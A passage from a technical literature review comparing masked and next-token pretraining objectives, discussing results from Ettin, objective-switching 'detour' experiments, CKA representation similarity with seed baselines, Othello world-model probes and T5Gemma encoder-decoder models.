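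Of the two kinds of switched model, the one that began with masked training and ended with next-token training scored higher on MNLI at all six sizes, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. The one that ended with masked training scored higher on retrieval at all six, by 1.6 to 2.5 points. MNLI scores therefore depend more on the long first phase of training, and retrieval scores more on the short last phase. Some benefit of the first phase for MNLI seems to survive 50 billion tokens of next-token training, though it could come from either the masked objective or the bidirectional attention. Weller and colleagues don't specify which attention mask the decoders used during fine-tuning, which would help in interpreting this result.

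Results on WinoGender, a test run without fine-tuning, suggest the opposite. The model decides which of two candidates a pronoun refers to, and guessing scores 50%. The 400M encoder scored 70.3%, but after its switch to next-token prediction it scored 54.0%, about the same as the decoder's 55.3%. The 1B encoder fell similarly, from 68.2% to 55.8%, and the standard errors are below 2 points. The switched encoder therefore lost its whole advantage on WinoGender, although it kept part of it on MNLI. Task scores alone can't show whether the switch destroyed the information the encoder used to resolve pronouns, or whether that information is still there but no longer affects the answer under a causal mask and a different scoring method.

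Weller and colleagues also used WinoGender sentences to test which pronouns the models choose. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders did, and both types favoured male ones. Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the masked objective, but the scoring also differed. The encoders filled in a blank, while the decoders chose the most probable complete sentence.

### Results by type of task

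Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained models of 210M, 610M and 1B parameters on the same educational web pages in the same order. They then fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention, including those trained on next-token prediction, and averaged the scores over five fine-tuning seeds. They tested four types of task: classifying whole texts (including MNLI), labelling names of people, places and organisations, extracting the answer to a question from a passage, and retrieving relevant texts. Each cell gives the score after masked training, with 40% of tokens masked, followed by the score after next-token training.

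| Task type | 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Labelling names | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Extracting answers | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

Next-token training does as well as masked training for labelling names in text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that this task depends less on context from both sides than the other tasks do, but they did not test this.

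The gap on extracting answers is very large, but at 610M parameters, nearly two thirds of it comes from ReCoRD, one of the three datasets, where the masked model scored 39.9 and the next-token model 0.4. A score so close to zero suggests that fine-tuning failed, so it is weak evidence of what the model had learned beforehand. On SQuAD, a more standard test, the masked model scored 77.8 and the next-token model 69.4.

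The short fine-tuning probably also inflates the gap on MNLI. It lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, less than a tenth of MNLI's roughly 390,000 training examples. In that time, a next-token model has to learn the task and adapt to bidirectional attention, which it has never used. At 1B parameters, it scored 71.9 on MNLI and the masked model scored 84.4, a gap of 12.5 points. The corresponding gap in Ettin, which fine-tuned on MNLI for one to four epochs, was 1.9 points. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a large part of the 12.5 points may come from changing the attention mask.

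Early in training, the next-token models were ahead. At 610M parameters, after 5,000 steps, they scored 78.6 on text classification and 65.2 on retrieval, compared with 72.5 and 54.5 for the masked models. This could be because next-token training makes more predictions per step. When 40% of the tokens are masked, 5,000 steps of masked training contain as many predictions as 2,000 steps of next-token training. At those two checkpoints, the masked and next-token models scored 72.5 and 73.6 on text classification, 89.4 and 89.5 on labelling names, and 27.9 and 26.9 on extracting answers. The only large difference was on retrieval (54.5 and 47.8).

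The number of targets can explain the early lead of next-token training but not the later lead of masked training. After 20,000 steps, the masked model had made as many predictions as a next-token model makes in 8,000 steps, yet it scored 85.6 on text classification, while the next-token model scored 80.6 after 10,000 steps.

### Next-token training first, masked training second

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained 610M-parameter models that switched from next-token prediction to masked prediction partway through, keeping the total number of steps fixed. The best split used next-token prediction for roughly the first quarter of the steps. It scored higher than masked training alone in 11 of 12 comparisons (four types of task at three training lengths). In the longest runs, of 42,000 steps, it raised the text classification score from 87.0 to 87.9 and the answer extraction score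 from 62.8 to 67.8. An even split scored 59.5 on answer extraction, lower than masked training alone.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The published confidence intervals cover variation between fine-tuning seeds but not between pretraining runs, because each recipe was run only once. The masked models at 610M, which differ only in how many tokens are masked, range from 86.4 to 87.6 on classifying texts and from 61.5 to 65.0 on extracting answers. The early switch beats the best masked model for each type of task, by about 0.3 points on three types and by 2.8 on extracting answers.

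In a second experiment, they took two finished 610M models and continued training both with masked prediction. One had started with masked training and the other with next-token training, each for 42,000 steps (about 99 billion tokens). Each cell gives the score of the model that started with masked training, then the other model's score.

| Additional masked training | Classifying texts | Extracting answers | Retrieval |
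|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 / 83.6 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 79.6 / 76.2 |
| 5 billion tokens | 87.1 / 85.4 | 63.6 / 47.9 | 80.4 / 78.6 |
| 28 billion tokens | 87.6 / 87.8 | 66.6 / 63.2 | 79.9 / 80.3 |
| 52 billion tokens | 87.5 / 88.4 | 67.7 / 66.6 | 80.5 / 80.7 |

The model that started with next-token training is behind on all three at first but slightly ahead on two by the end. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that adapting an existing next-token model is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

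### Why the studies disagree about switching

Weller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because their decoder still did not match an encoder after 50 billion tokens of masked training. In both studies, the switched decoders came close to the models trained only with masking on retrieval, but the results differ on MNLI. After 52 billion additional tokens, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' switched model scored 84.0 and the all-masked one 83.3, while Ettin's switched 400M decoder scored 87.6 and the encoder 91.3.

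The two studies might disagree because the second phase made up different shares of total training. Its absolute length does not explain the difference, since both studies switched a finished model to a new objective for about 50 billion tokens. Masked training made up about a third of all the training that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' switched model received, but only 2.4% for Ettin's 400M decoder. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' shortest run, where the share was 4.5%, the switched model also scored lower on MNLI (78.2 against 82.9), in agreement with Ettin.

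Ettin's decoders also made fewer predictions per token in the second phase, because Weller and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues masked 40%. That gives about 7.5 billion predictions for Ettin, compared with roughly 21 billion. By this count, Ettin's second phase falls between the 5-billion-token run (1.9 billion predictions), where the switched model was clearly behind, and the 28-billion-token run (11 billion), where it had nearly caught up. Ettin also differs in using the vector before the blank, and neither study tested the effect of this.

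Weller and colleagues instead think that starting with next-token prediction helped in the other study because 100 billion tokens is a short training run, in which a model learns faster if it has a target at every token. The early checkpoints fit this explanation. The continued-training experiment fits it less well, since the masked model was already ahead on everything except labelling names when the objective was switched. The next-token model may still have learned more than its scores indicated, if fine-tuning with an unfamiliar attention mask lowered them.

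Fine-tuning is a less likely explanation for the disagreement itself. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' comparison, both models had been trained with bidirectional attention before fine-tuning, so the short fine-tuning schedule did not disadvantage only one of them. A better test would be to continue training an Ettin decoder on masked prediction for several hundred billion tokens and see whether the gap on MNLI closes.

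### Direct comparisons of the representations

None of these experiments examines the models' vectors. Weller and colleagues released more than 200 checkpoints and the order of the training data, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues released their models, so others could run probes or compute CKA. A search of preprints that mention Ettin found no probing or similarity study of the pairs. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) studies many model families layer by layer, but it uses public models such as BERT, T5 and GPT-2, which differ in training data as well as objective, and it tests decoders only on multiple-choice questions. The closest work is *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), which switches encoders to next-token prediction and back and examines how their layers change.

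The Ettin suite has only one encoder and one decoder of each size, so a direct comparison of the pairs would lack a baseline for how much representations vary with the random seed alone. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' models offer a partial substitute. At each size, they trained four masked models on the same texts in the same order, with masking rates from 20% to 50%. If a masked model and a next-token model were at least as similar as two of these masked models, there would be little reason to think that changing the objective had reshaped the representations.

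## Switching an encoder to next-token prediction and back

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) took a trained encoder, continued training it on medical text with next-token prediction, then returned it to masked prediction. Unlike Weller et al. and Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., who had also switched objectives, they compared the models' representations as well as their task scores. They also measured how much models differ because of the random seed alone, a baseline that the Ettin pairs lack.

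### The detour and its control

The experiments started from the English encoder ModernBERT and its French counterpart ModernCamemBERT, each in a 22-layer Base version (about 150 million parameters) and a 28-layer Large version (350 million). In the main experiment, the French Base model trained on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text with a causal mask and next-token prediction. It then returned to bidirectional attention and trained on another 1 billion tokens with 15% of them masked. Touchent and de la Clergerie call the first phase a detour. Their control model used the same data and compute but trained with masked prediction throughout, masking 30% of tokens in the first phase and 15% in the second, so it made only about 3 billion predictions, compared with about 10 billion for the detour model.

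After fine-tuning on eight French tasks, the detour model averaged an F1 of 61.6, compared with 58.9 for the control and 56.7 for the starting encoder. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. At the Large size, the detour model scored 64.2 and the control 63.0. On 11 English tasks, the detour gained 0.5 points at Base after 10 billion tokens. After 50 billion, it gained 0.3 at Base and 0.8 at Large.

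*ModernCamemBERT-bio*, a French companion paper by the same researchers, gives 95% confidence intervals of 1.0 to 4.6 points for the French Base gain and 0.1 to 2.3 for the Large one. These intervals cover variation between tasks, not between training runs. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained a second masked model for their similarity analysis but do not report its task scores, which would have helped show how much of the gain could be due to chance. The two papers also give different lengths for the first phase of the French Large models, 25 billion tokens in one and 50 billion in the other.

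The French Base gains vary a great deal by task:

| Task | Type | Control | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANTEMIST | codes for a whole document | 64.9 | 71.0 |
| FrACCO, 30 codes | codes for a whole document | 69.9 | 74.8 |
| DiaMED | medical specialty of a case | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| FrACCO, 100 codes | codes for a whole document | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| DisTEMIST | codes for a whole document | 23.5 | 25.5 |
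| MedDialog | topics of a dialogue | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| Medline | labelling medical terms in titles | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| EMEA | labelling medical terms in drug leaflets | 68.5 | 68.6 |

In the French results, the detour helps when the model has to judge a whole document from one vector. This description fits the French results better than the companion paper's, which links the gains to long documents, because the detour hardly helped on the EMEA leaflets, whose median length of 1,067 tokens is about the same as that of FrACCO's cancer reports. The English results don't follow this pattern. On phenotyping, which classifies clinical documents of up to 8,192 tokens, the detour changed the score by between −0.3 and +0.3 points. On de-identification, which labels identifying details such as names where they occur, it raised the score by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

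Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English gains are smaller because ModernBERT had probably already been trained on biomedical text. In an outside evaluation, reported on the model page for Doctolib's *DoctoModernBERT-fr-base*, the released French Base model outperformed its starting encoder on all seven tasks. The evaluation did not include a control model trained on the same text with masking alone, so the gain could come from the medical text alone.

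### Divergence between objectives and between seeds

Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the two models' representations on 500 French clinical texts. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors in each text, then calculated the divergence between the models as 1 minus their linear CKA.

They also measured the divergence between two masked models with different random seeds. These models shared their starting weights and saw the same text in the same order. Only the choice of masked tokens and the dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training) differed. For each layer, this gives the ratio

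$$r = \frac{1-\text{CKA}(\text{detour},\ \text{masked}_1)}{1-\text{CKA}(\text{masked}_2,\ \text{masked}_1)},$$

which is 1 if changing the objective makes no more difference than changing the seed.

Over all layers of the French Base model, the divergence was about 56.5% between objectives and 49.7% between seeds. In layers 0 to 7, however, the objective's effect was more than nine times as large as seed noise according to the paper's introduction, and 5 to 44 times as large, depending on the layer, according to its analysis. In the remaining layers, the two were about equal.

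The highest ratios are partly due to the small divergence between seeds, which is the denominator. A divergence of 22% between objectives and 0.5% between seeds would give a ratio of 44. Both masked models continued with an objective they had already been trained on, so their lower layers would be expected to change little, and any large change there would stand out. The low-layer result is still much stronger evidence than the overall gap of 7 points, which is based on one pair of runs for each comparison.

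The overall divergence stayed within 0.6 points during another 8 billion tokens of masked training. This alone does not show that the next-token training had a permanent effect, because two masked runs would not be expected to converge on the same representations either. The low-layer ratios are better evidence of a lasting effect, since changing only the seed produces little divergence in those layers.

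### What high seed noise means for other comparisons

The second masked model, which differs from the first only in its seed, shows almost nine tenths of the 56.5% divergence, so most of that divergence cannot be attributed to next-token training. The early comparisons of released BERT and GPT models had no such baseline, and their models also started from different weights.

High variation between seeds can also hide an effect of the objective. If the overall figure is a plain average over 22 layers, the upper 14 layers must have diverged by 67 to 78% on average between seeds. Divergence cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio there could not rise much above 1.5, however much the objective mattered. Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that both objectives modify these layers similarly, but the ratio is not enough evidence for that.

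A CKA of 0.2 or 0.3 seems surprisingly low for two such closely related models. This could be because a few rogue dimensions changed between the runs and dominated the score. Standardising the coordinates before computing CKA would test this.

CKA can be high by chance, which makes the layers harder to compare. Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives a CKA of 0.61 for unrelated random vectors of width 768 on 500 texts. The chance level is lower for real vectors, which vary mostly in fewer directions, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that it changes with each layer's effective dimension. The debiased version of CKA avoids this problem, but Touchent and de la Clergerie did not use it.

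*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) extends the control of shuffling one model's examples to any similarity measure. This control tests whether two representations are related at all. To test whether they are less closely related than two runs of the same recipe, researchers still need a baseline from runs with different seeds.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports middle-layer CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 among three next-token models and at most 0.11 between any of them and the encoder of FLAN-T5. This gap does not clearly show an effect of architecture or objective. A second measure, the number of nearest neighbours a text shares across two models, gave overlapping ranges for the two sets of model pairs, and the comparison has no baseline from models that differ only in random seed.

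CKA can stay within the seed baseline even when a representation has lost a lot of information. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) removed components from BERT's representations and compared the resulting change in CKA with the difference between two BERTs trained from different seeds. The change exceeded the seed difference only after almost all the components were gone.

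Seed noise is not always this large. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer GPT-style models on an artificial language, some to predict the next token and others to judge whether sentences were grammatical. For each model, they measured how dissimilar its vectors were for every pair of sentences. These dissimilarities correlated at 0.71 to 0.78 between models trained on the same objective with different seeds, but only at about 0.08 between models trained on different objectives. However, judging grammar differs more from next-token prediction than filling in blanks does, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training inputs differed too.

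The noise also depends on what a researcher compares. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed CKA between layers of the same model, and the resulting tables correlated above 0.99 across seeds. Such tables could make comparisons of objectives more stable, but two models with matching tables can still have different vectors at each layer.

### Freezing layers as a test

CKA can show where representations differ, but not whether the difference affects performance on the tasks. Touchent and de la Clergerie therefore repeated the French Base training with the weights of some layers frozen.

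| Frozen layers | When | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (detour) | – | 61.6 |
| 0–7 | next-token phase | 59.3 |
| 8–14 | next-token phase | 61.2 |
| 0–7 | return to masked prediction | 61.2 |
| None (masked control) | – | 58.9 |

Freezing the lower layers during the next-token phase removed most of the gain. This is causal evidence because the researchers blocked a specific change and observed the result. Freezing the middle layers is a useful control because it leaves almost as few layers to train, yet it lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The last freezing experiment indicates that the lower layers need no further training after the next-token phase.

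The experiment did not include a masked model with frozen lower layers. If freezing also lowered that model's score by 2 points, the right conclusion would be that adapting to medical text requires changes in the lower layers under any objective. Touchent and de la Clergerie also write that the benefit disappears entirely, because the difference between 59.3 and 58.9 was not significant (p = 0.25). This result does not show that the two models are equal, and the test does not cover variation between training runs.

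They next copied groups of layers from the finished detour model into the finished masked one, and trained a linear probe on DiaMED. The original detour model scored 39.9 and the original masked model scored 32.8. Copying layers 0–7 gave 31.9, layers 8–14 gave 35.3 and layers 15–21 gave 32.4. The lower layers therefore seem to help only together with upper layers that were trained with them. The differences between the three combined models may be partly noise, because DiaMED's test set has only 154 documents.

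### Finding an inserted fact

The detour model was also better than the masked model at detecting a fact in a long document. Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted a sentence such as "The patient received 200 mg of morphine intravenously", translated here from French, into texts of 512 to 8,192 tokens. They froze each encoder and trained a small neural network to decide, from the vector at the start-of-text marker, whether a given fact was present. The detour model scored 62.2% and the masked model 51.6%, while guessing would score 50%.

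These scores correspond to 140 and 116 correct answers out of 225. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 20 points. The masked model's score fell from 57% at 512 tokens to 43% at 8,192, which Touchent and de la Clergerie interpret as a loss of information over distance. But with about 45 test examples per length, a model that always guessed could easily produce both scores. The small network may also have failed to train.

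Their explanation is that masked training encodes some positions poorly because it rarely masks them. But masks fall at random, so over billions of tokens no part of a document is systematically left out. Next-token training also did not train the start-of-text marker to summarise what follows, because the marker cannot attend to later tokens under a causal mask. The improvement must come from better vectors at other positions, from the return to masked prediction, or from both.

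### The reverse experiment on a decoder

Touchent and de la Clergerie also ran the reverse experiment on a next-token model, Google's 270-million-parameter decoder Gemma-3. They removed its causal mask and trained it on masked prediction for 10 billion tokens, then restored the mask and trained it on next-token prediction for 1 billion. Gemma-3's divergence was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for the French Large encoder.

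They suggest that next-token prediction erases earlier changes more effectively because it has a target at every token, while the encoder's return phase had targets at only 15% of tokens. But the French Base model's longer return phase weakens this explanation. The model made about 1.4 billion predictions over 9.5 billion tokens, more than Gemma-3's 1 billion predictions, and its divergence did not fall.

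The experiment has no seed baseline for Gemma-3, so that model's 26.3% could be mostly noise or mostly an effect of the detour. The models also differ in family, language and earlier training data, and Touchent and de la Clergerie call the comparison exploratory. Diffusion models that start from next-token weights present a similar problem, because lasting traces of those weights can be mistaken for effects of the new objective.

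### More predictions or a different attention mask

Touchent and de la Clergerie also explain the detour's benefit mainly by the larger number of targets, which may change the lower layers more. Their companion paper calls this explanation only plausible, which seems right, because the detour changed the attention mask too, and none of their experiments separates the two changes.

The English results give some reason to doubt that the number of predictions alone explains the scores. The Base detour model scored 77.8 after about 10 billion predictions, while the Base control scored 77.7 after nearly 16 billion in its longer, 50-billion-token run. This evidence is weak because the two runs used different mixtures of text and English scores varied little overall.

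Switching to a causal attention mask could plausibly change the lower layers on its own. They had learned to combine words from both sides, and the causal mask hid the words on the right. Freezing these layers would prevent them both from adapting to the mask and from learning from the extra predictions, so the freezing experiments fit both explanations.

Other studies show that the attention mask can affect results when the loss stays fixed, but they differ on which mask works better. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma models on GLUE and got better results with bidirectional attention than with causal attention. *Learn Before Represent* (2026) applied contrastive training to models that had first learned to compress text under a causal mask, and got better results with causal attention.

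To test directly whether the gain comes from making more predictions, one could repeat the detour with a causal mask but count the next-token loss at only 30% of positions, chosen at random. The detour and control would then make equally many predictions in the first phase, so any remaining gain would need another cause. One could also keep the masked loss and change only the attention. *WeDLM* (2025) shows that this is possible without hiding the right-hand context, by ordering the tokens so that every masked position can attend to all the visible ones under a causal mask.

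## Encoder-decoder models

The detour experiments changed the objective of a single stack of layers that both processes the text and produces the prediction. T5 and BART split these jobs between an encoder and a decoder. The split could change what information a model represents, or only where the model represents it.

### What the decoder takes over

BERT computes probabilities for the missing word in "The chef □ the soup" by passing its top-layer vector at the blank through a simple output layer. T5's encoder has no output layer. Instead, each decoder position uses cross-attention to take a weighted mixture of the encoder's top-layer vectors, and the decoder's layers turn that mixture into a prediction. The encoder therefore has to preserve the information the decoder uses, but its vectors don't have to resemble predictions.

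This suggests that the encoder's upper layers should differ from those of other models. As in Voita and colleagues' translation encoder, they should lose only a little information about the current word's identity, and probes should work about as well on the top layer as on the middle layers.

The loss doesn't guarantee this, however. The encoder could compute "burned" at the blank for the decoder to copy, or it could pass on the visible words, from which the decoder could infer the missing one. Both solutions can give the same probabilities. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't rule out either solution, because it concerns the layer just before the output, which is the decoder's last layer.

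Meng and colleagues ran a relevant test with their masked encoder and its small extra network. They varied what the encoder receives and what it passes on:

| Encoder reads | Extra network receives | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| words and mask symbols | (no extra network) | 85.2 |
| words and mask symbols | all the encoder's vectors | 85.1 |
| words and mask symbols | the encoder's vectors at visible words only | 85.9 |
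| visible words only | the encoder's vectors at visible words only | 86.1 |

Adding the network alone barely changed the score. The score rose when the network stopped receiving the encoder's vectors at the blanks, so the encoder no longer had to prepare predictions there. This fits the idea that having to produce the output makes the encoder's representations worse. But the differences are at most 1 point, and the scores are medians over five fine-tuning runs, which don't capture variation between pretraining runs.

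The extra network had four layers and bidirectional attention. The score fell to 84.8 with six layers, and was 85.5 with a causal network that generates the whole text, as BART's decoder does. Meng and colleagues suggest that a strong decoder can learn the task without good encoder vectors. If so, a full-sized decoder like T5's may do some of the encoder's work as well as generate the output.

### Probes of T5 and BART

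*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes a study by Koto and colleagues that probed how well T5 and BART represent the relations between parts of a document. The tasks included choosing a connective such as "because" and deciding which of two passages is the main one. BART's encoder layers did best, and its decoder layers did comparatively poorly. T5 showed a similar pattern. The survey concludes that decoder layers focus on generation. Another possible explanation is the attention mask, which gives each decoder position access only to earlier words of the output. The decoder can also get information from the encoder, so it has less need to store that information itself.

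Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten encoder-only and decoder-only models for 58 psychological properties of words and found that the final layer was rarely the best. How the results varied across layers also depended on whether they extracted a word's vector in context or in isolation. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 56 probing studies of syntax and found that the middle layers most often gave the best results. T5 should depart from this pattern if the decoder really frees the encoder's top layers, but Tikhomirova and Wulff tested no encoder-decoder models.

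ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words, provides some indirect support. Its top layer never has to predict a word, and *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) reports that ELECTRA tends to carry linguistic information in higher layers than BERT does. Both models have bidirectional attention, so the attention mask can't explain this difference.

*DecoderLens* (2023) uses the decoder in place of a probe. It stops the encoder at an intermediate layer, passes that layer's vectors to the decoder, and examines the text the decoder generates. This comes closer than training a new classifier to testing what the model can use. But the decoder was trained only on top-layer vectors, so poor output from a lower layer may mean that the format is unfamiliar, not that the information is missing.

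### Seven models trained on Othello games

Othello is a board game in which each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's discs. A game record lists only the moves, so a model that predicts legal moves has to keep track of the board in some way. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on such records and compared their vectors. GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only models, while BART, T5 and Flan-T5 (T5 further trained on instructions) are encoder-decoder models.

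Each model had two versions, one with its released language weights and one without. The versions trained on up to 132,588 real games or 23.8 million synthetic ones. With all the synthetic games, every version predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. With less data, language pretraining usually raised the error rate. After 2,000 real games, for example, BART's error rate was 54.0% with pretrained weights and 25.2% without. Neither architecture was clearly better.

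Yuan and Søgaard compared the representations of the versions without language pretraining, trained on 20,000 games. They took the vectors from the decoder's last layer at the same moves in the same games and aligned them with Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that maps one model's vectors closest to the other's. They refined this map on the best-matching pairs and reported the average cosine similarity on test games. They also tried aligning the vectors without specifying which ones belonged together. For this, they trained a separate network to tell the two models' vectors apart while training the map to make this impossible.

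Each cell gives the similarity in per cent with known pairs, then without them.

| Models | Architectures | Real games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BART | different | 81.4 / 80.3 | 93.1 / 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | different | 83.0 / 76.4 | 85.0 / 80.1 |
| BART and Mistral | different | 88.0 / 96.1 | 79.1 / 97.2 |
| BART and T5 | same | 69.2 / 85.2 | 84.5 / 81.1 |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | same | 90.3 / 80.3 | 77.2 / 82.6 |
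| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | same | 80.1 / 76.2 | 74.2 / 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | same | 84.2 / 81.3 | 80.1 / 84.9 |

When the pairs are known, the average similarity between models with different architectures is 84% on real games and 86% on synthetic ones, compared with 81% and 79% between models with the same architecture. These scores therefore provide no evidence that having an encoder matters.

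But the encoders in this experiment received almost no information. Yuan and Søgaard gave BART's encoder only the first move and trained the decoder to generate the rest, and they treated T5 similarly. Othello has four legal opening moves, so the encoder could supply at most 2 bits about the game. All the models also learned to predict the next move rather than reconstruct corrupted games, so the experiment compares several next-token decoders and doesn't test denoising.

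Some similarity in the last layer would follow from the shared task, because Marconato and colleagues' theorem relates the final vectors of any two models that assign the same probabilities. The theorem covers only the parts of the vectors that affect those probabilities. With 60 possible moves, these parts span at most 59 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Two models could therefore agree in these parts and still represent the board differently in lower layers. Yuan and Søgaard also compared GPT-2 and a smaller Flan-T5 across all 12 decoder layers, and found particularly high similarity near the top. Models with different objectives tend to diverge in those layers, so this similarity is also consistent with an effect of the shared prediction target.

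The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If unrelated vectors within each model have an average cosine of 0.8 because they lie in a narrow cone, a rotation that only lines up the two cones gives a cosine of about 0.8 between any two vectors, even from different games. Subtracting the mean or shuffling the pairs would reveal this, but Yuan and Søgaard report neither, and they don't compare the results with untrained models or different seeds. For BART and Mistral on synthetic games, the similarity was much higher without known pairs (97.2%) than with them (79.1%). Extra information should not make the alignment so much worse, so the scores may partly measure something other than agreement about the same moves.

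The compared models had also learned the rules only partially. After 20,000 synthetic games, between 27% and 38% of their predicted moves were illegal. Yuan and Søgaard see the high similarities as strong evidence that language models learn the board, but the similarities are weak evidence about encoders.

### Turning Gemma into an encoder-decoder

Google's T5Gemma models give the encoder a larger role. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (*Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, 2025) copied the weights of Gemma 2, a next-token model, into both an encoder and a decoder. They gave the encoder bidirectional attention and, when the two were the same size, initialised the cross-attention from Gemma's self-attention. They then trained the combined model on up to 2 trillion tokens with one of two objectives.

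In prefix language modelling, the encoder reads the first half of a text and the decoder predicts the second half. The alternative, UL2, mixes denoising tasks that hide short or long stretches of text. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the encoder on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by training a classifier on the last token's vector and fine-tuning the whole encoder. They also averaged the complete model's scores on general benchmarks, including maths, coding and translation, which it answers in text. Each cell gives the score for prefix training, then for UL2. Model names give the encoder's size first.

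| Model | SuperGLUE, before instruction tuning | SuperGLUE, after | Benchmarks, before | Benchmarks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.8 / 69.6 | 68.8 / 69.4 | 22.8 / 23.1 | 9.8 / 10.7 |
| Base | 71.2 / 71.5 | 72.3 / 73.6 | 26.9 / 26.0 | 12.9 / 11.1 |
| Large | 78.7 / 79.7 | 78.1 / 80.3 | 31.6 / 30.9 | 17.5 / 18.9 |
| XL | 84.4 / 85.4 | 85.7 / 87.0 | 39.5 / 38.5 | 30.7 / 29.2 |
| 2B-2B | 88.1 / 88.1 | 88.3 / 90.5 | 49.7 / 50.1 | 46.4 / 42.4 |
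| 9B-2B | 90.2 / 90.7 | 90.6 / 91.3 | 55.0 / 52.9 | 49.3 / 45.7 |
| 9B-9B | 91.4 / 91.8 | 91.8 / 91.6 | 63.1 / 63.9 | 62.9 / 61.5 |

(The benchmarks before and after tuning are different sets, so those two columns aren't comparable.)

UL2 did better than prefix training on SuperGLUE in 11 of 14 comparisons, by at most 2.2 points. Prefix training did better on the benchmarks in four of seven comparisons before instruction tuning and five of seven after it. Google DeepMind's *T5Gemma* page accordingly presents prefix training as the choice for generation and UL2 for high-quality representations.

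The generation result may not be due to the objective, because only the prefix models were trained by distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's full set of probabilities instead of just the correct token. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) later applied distillation to both objectives in *T5Gemma 2*, starting from Gemma 3. On the general benchmarks before instruction tuning, UL2 scored 30.5 and prefix training 30.1 with a 270M encoder and decoder. At 1B, they scored 40.2 and 38.8. UL2 without distillation also beat prefix training with it, scoring 30.6 and 39.8 at the two sizes. They report no such comparison after instruction tuning, where prefix training had its clearest lead in the earlier experiments.

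The two objectives also overlap. The most heavily weighted task in T5Gemma 2's version of UL2 hides a single stretch covering three quarters of the text. When that stretch comes at the end, the task is prefix language modelling with a shorter prefix.

### Attention, size and access to information

The conversion affected SuperGLUE scores much more than the choice between the two objectives did. Before instruction tuning, Gemma 2 2B scored 75.5 and both 2B-2B models scored 88.1. But Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B scored 86.2, close to the 87.9 of the prefix-trained 2B-2B model after the same stages of tuning. At 9B, tuning similarly reduced the gap from 8.9 points to 1.6. Much of the useful information may already have been in Gemma, in a form that fine-tuning on SuperGLUE alone did not use. Results from the smaller models don't support this explanation, since at XL the decoder-only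 model still trailed by 16.5 points after tuning.

Parameter counts complicate all these comparisons. The 2B-2B model has twice as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B but needs about the same computation to run. *UL2* (2022), which introduced the denoising mixture, acknowledges that the same problem prevented an easy comparison.

An ablation in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* separates the effect of the attention mask from that of adding an encoder. After instruction tuning, the 2B-2B model's benchmark score was 46.4 with bidirectional attention in the encoder and 41.7 with a causal mask, compared with 39.0 for Gemma 2 2B. Bidirectional attention therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 7.4 points gained. The other 2.7 could come from the separate decoder, the extra parameters or the additional training. Zhang and colleagues do not report SuperGLUE scores for the causal encoder, so the mask's effect on the representations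 is unknown.

Models whose encoder and decoder differ in size provide some evidence about what each part contributes. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the 2B-2B model scored 51.2. Replacing its encoder with the 9B one raised the score to 66.2, and replacing the decoder as well raised it to 75.2. The encoder evidently does more than pass on the words of the question. It may recall relevant facts itself or represent the question in a way that helps the decoder recall them.

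### Encoder-decoders trained on the same text from the start

Since T5Gemma starts from next-token weights, it can't show what an encoder-decoder learns when trained from scratch. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained both types from scratch on the same 1.6 trillion tokens of text, at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models predicted every token, while the encoder-decoders used prefix training and predicted only half of them.

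The decoder-only models did better than the encoder-decoders when given a few examples of a task in the prompt, even when both predicted text about equally well. After instruction tuning, the two types performed similarly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the earlier gap arose mostly because next-token training is closer to the test format. If so, the encoder-decoders hadn't necessarily learned less.

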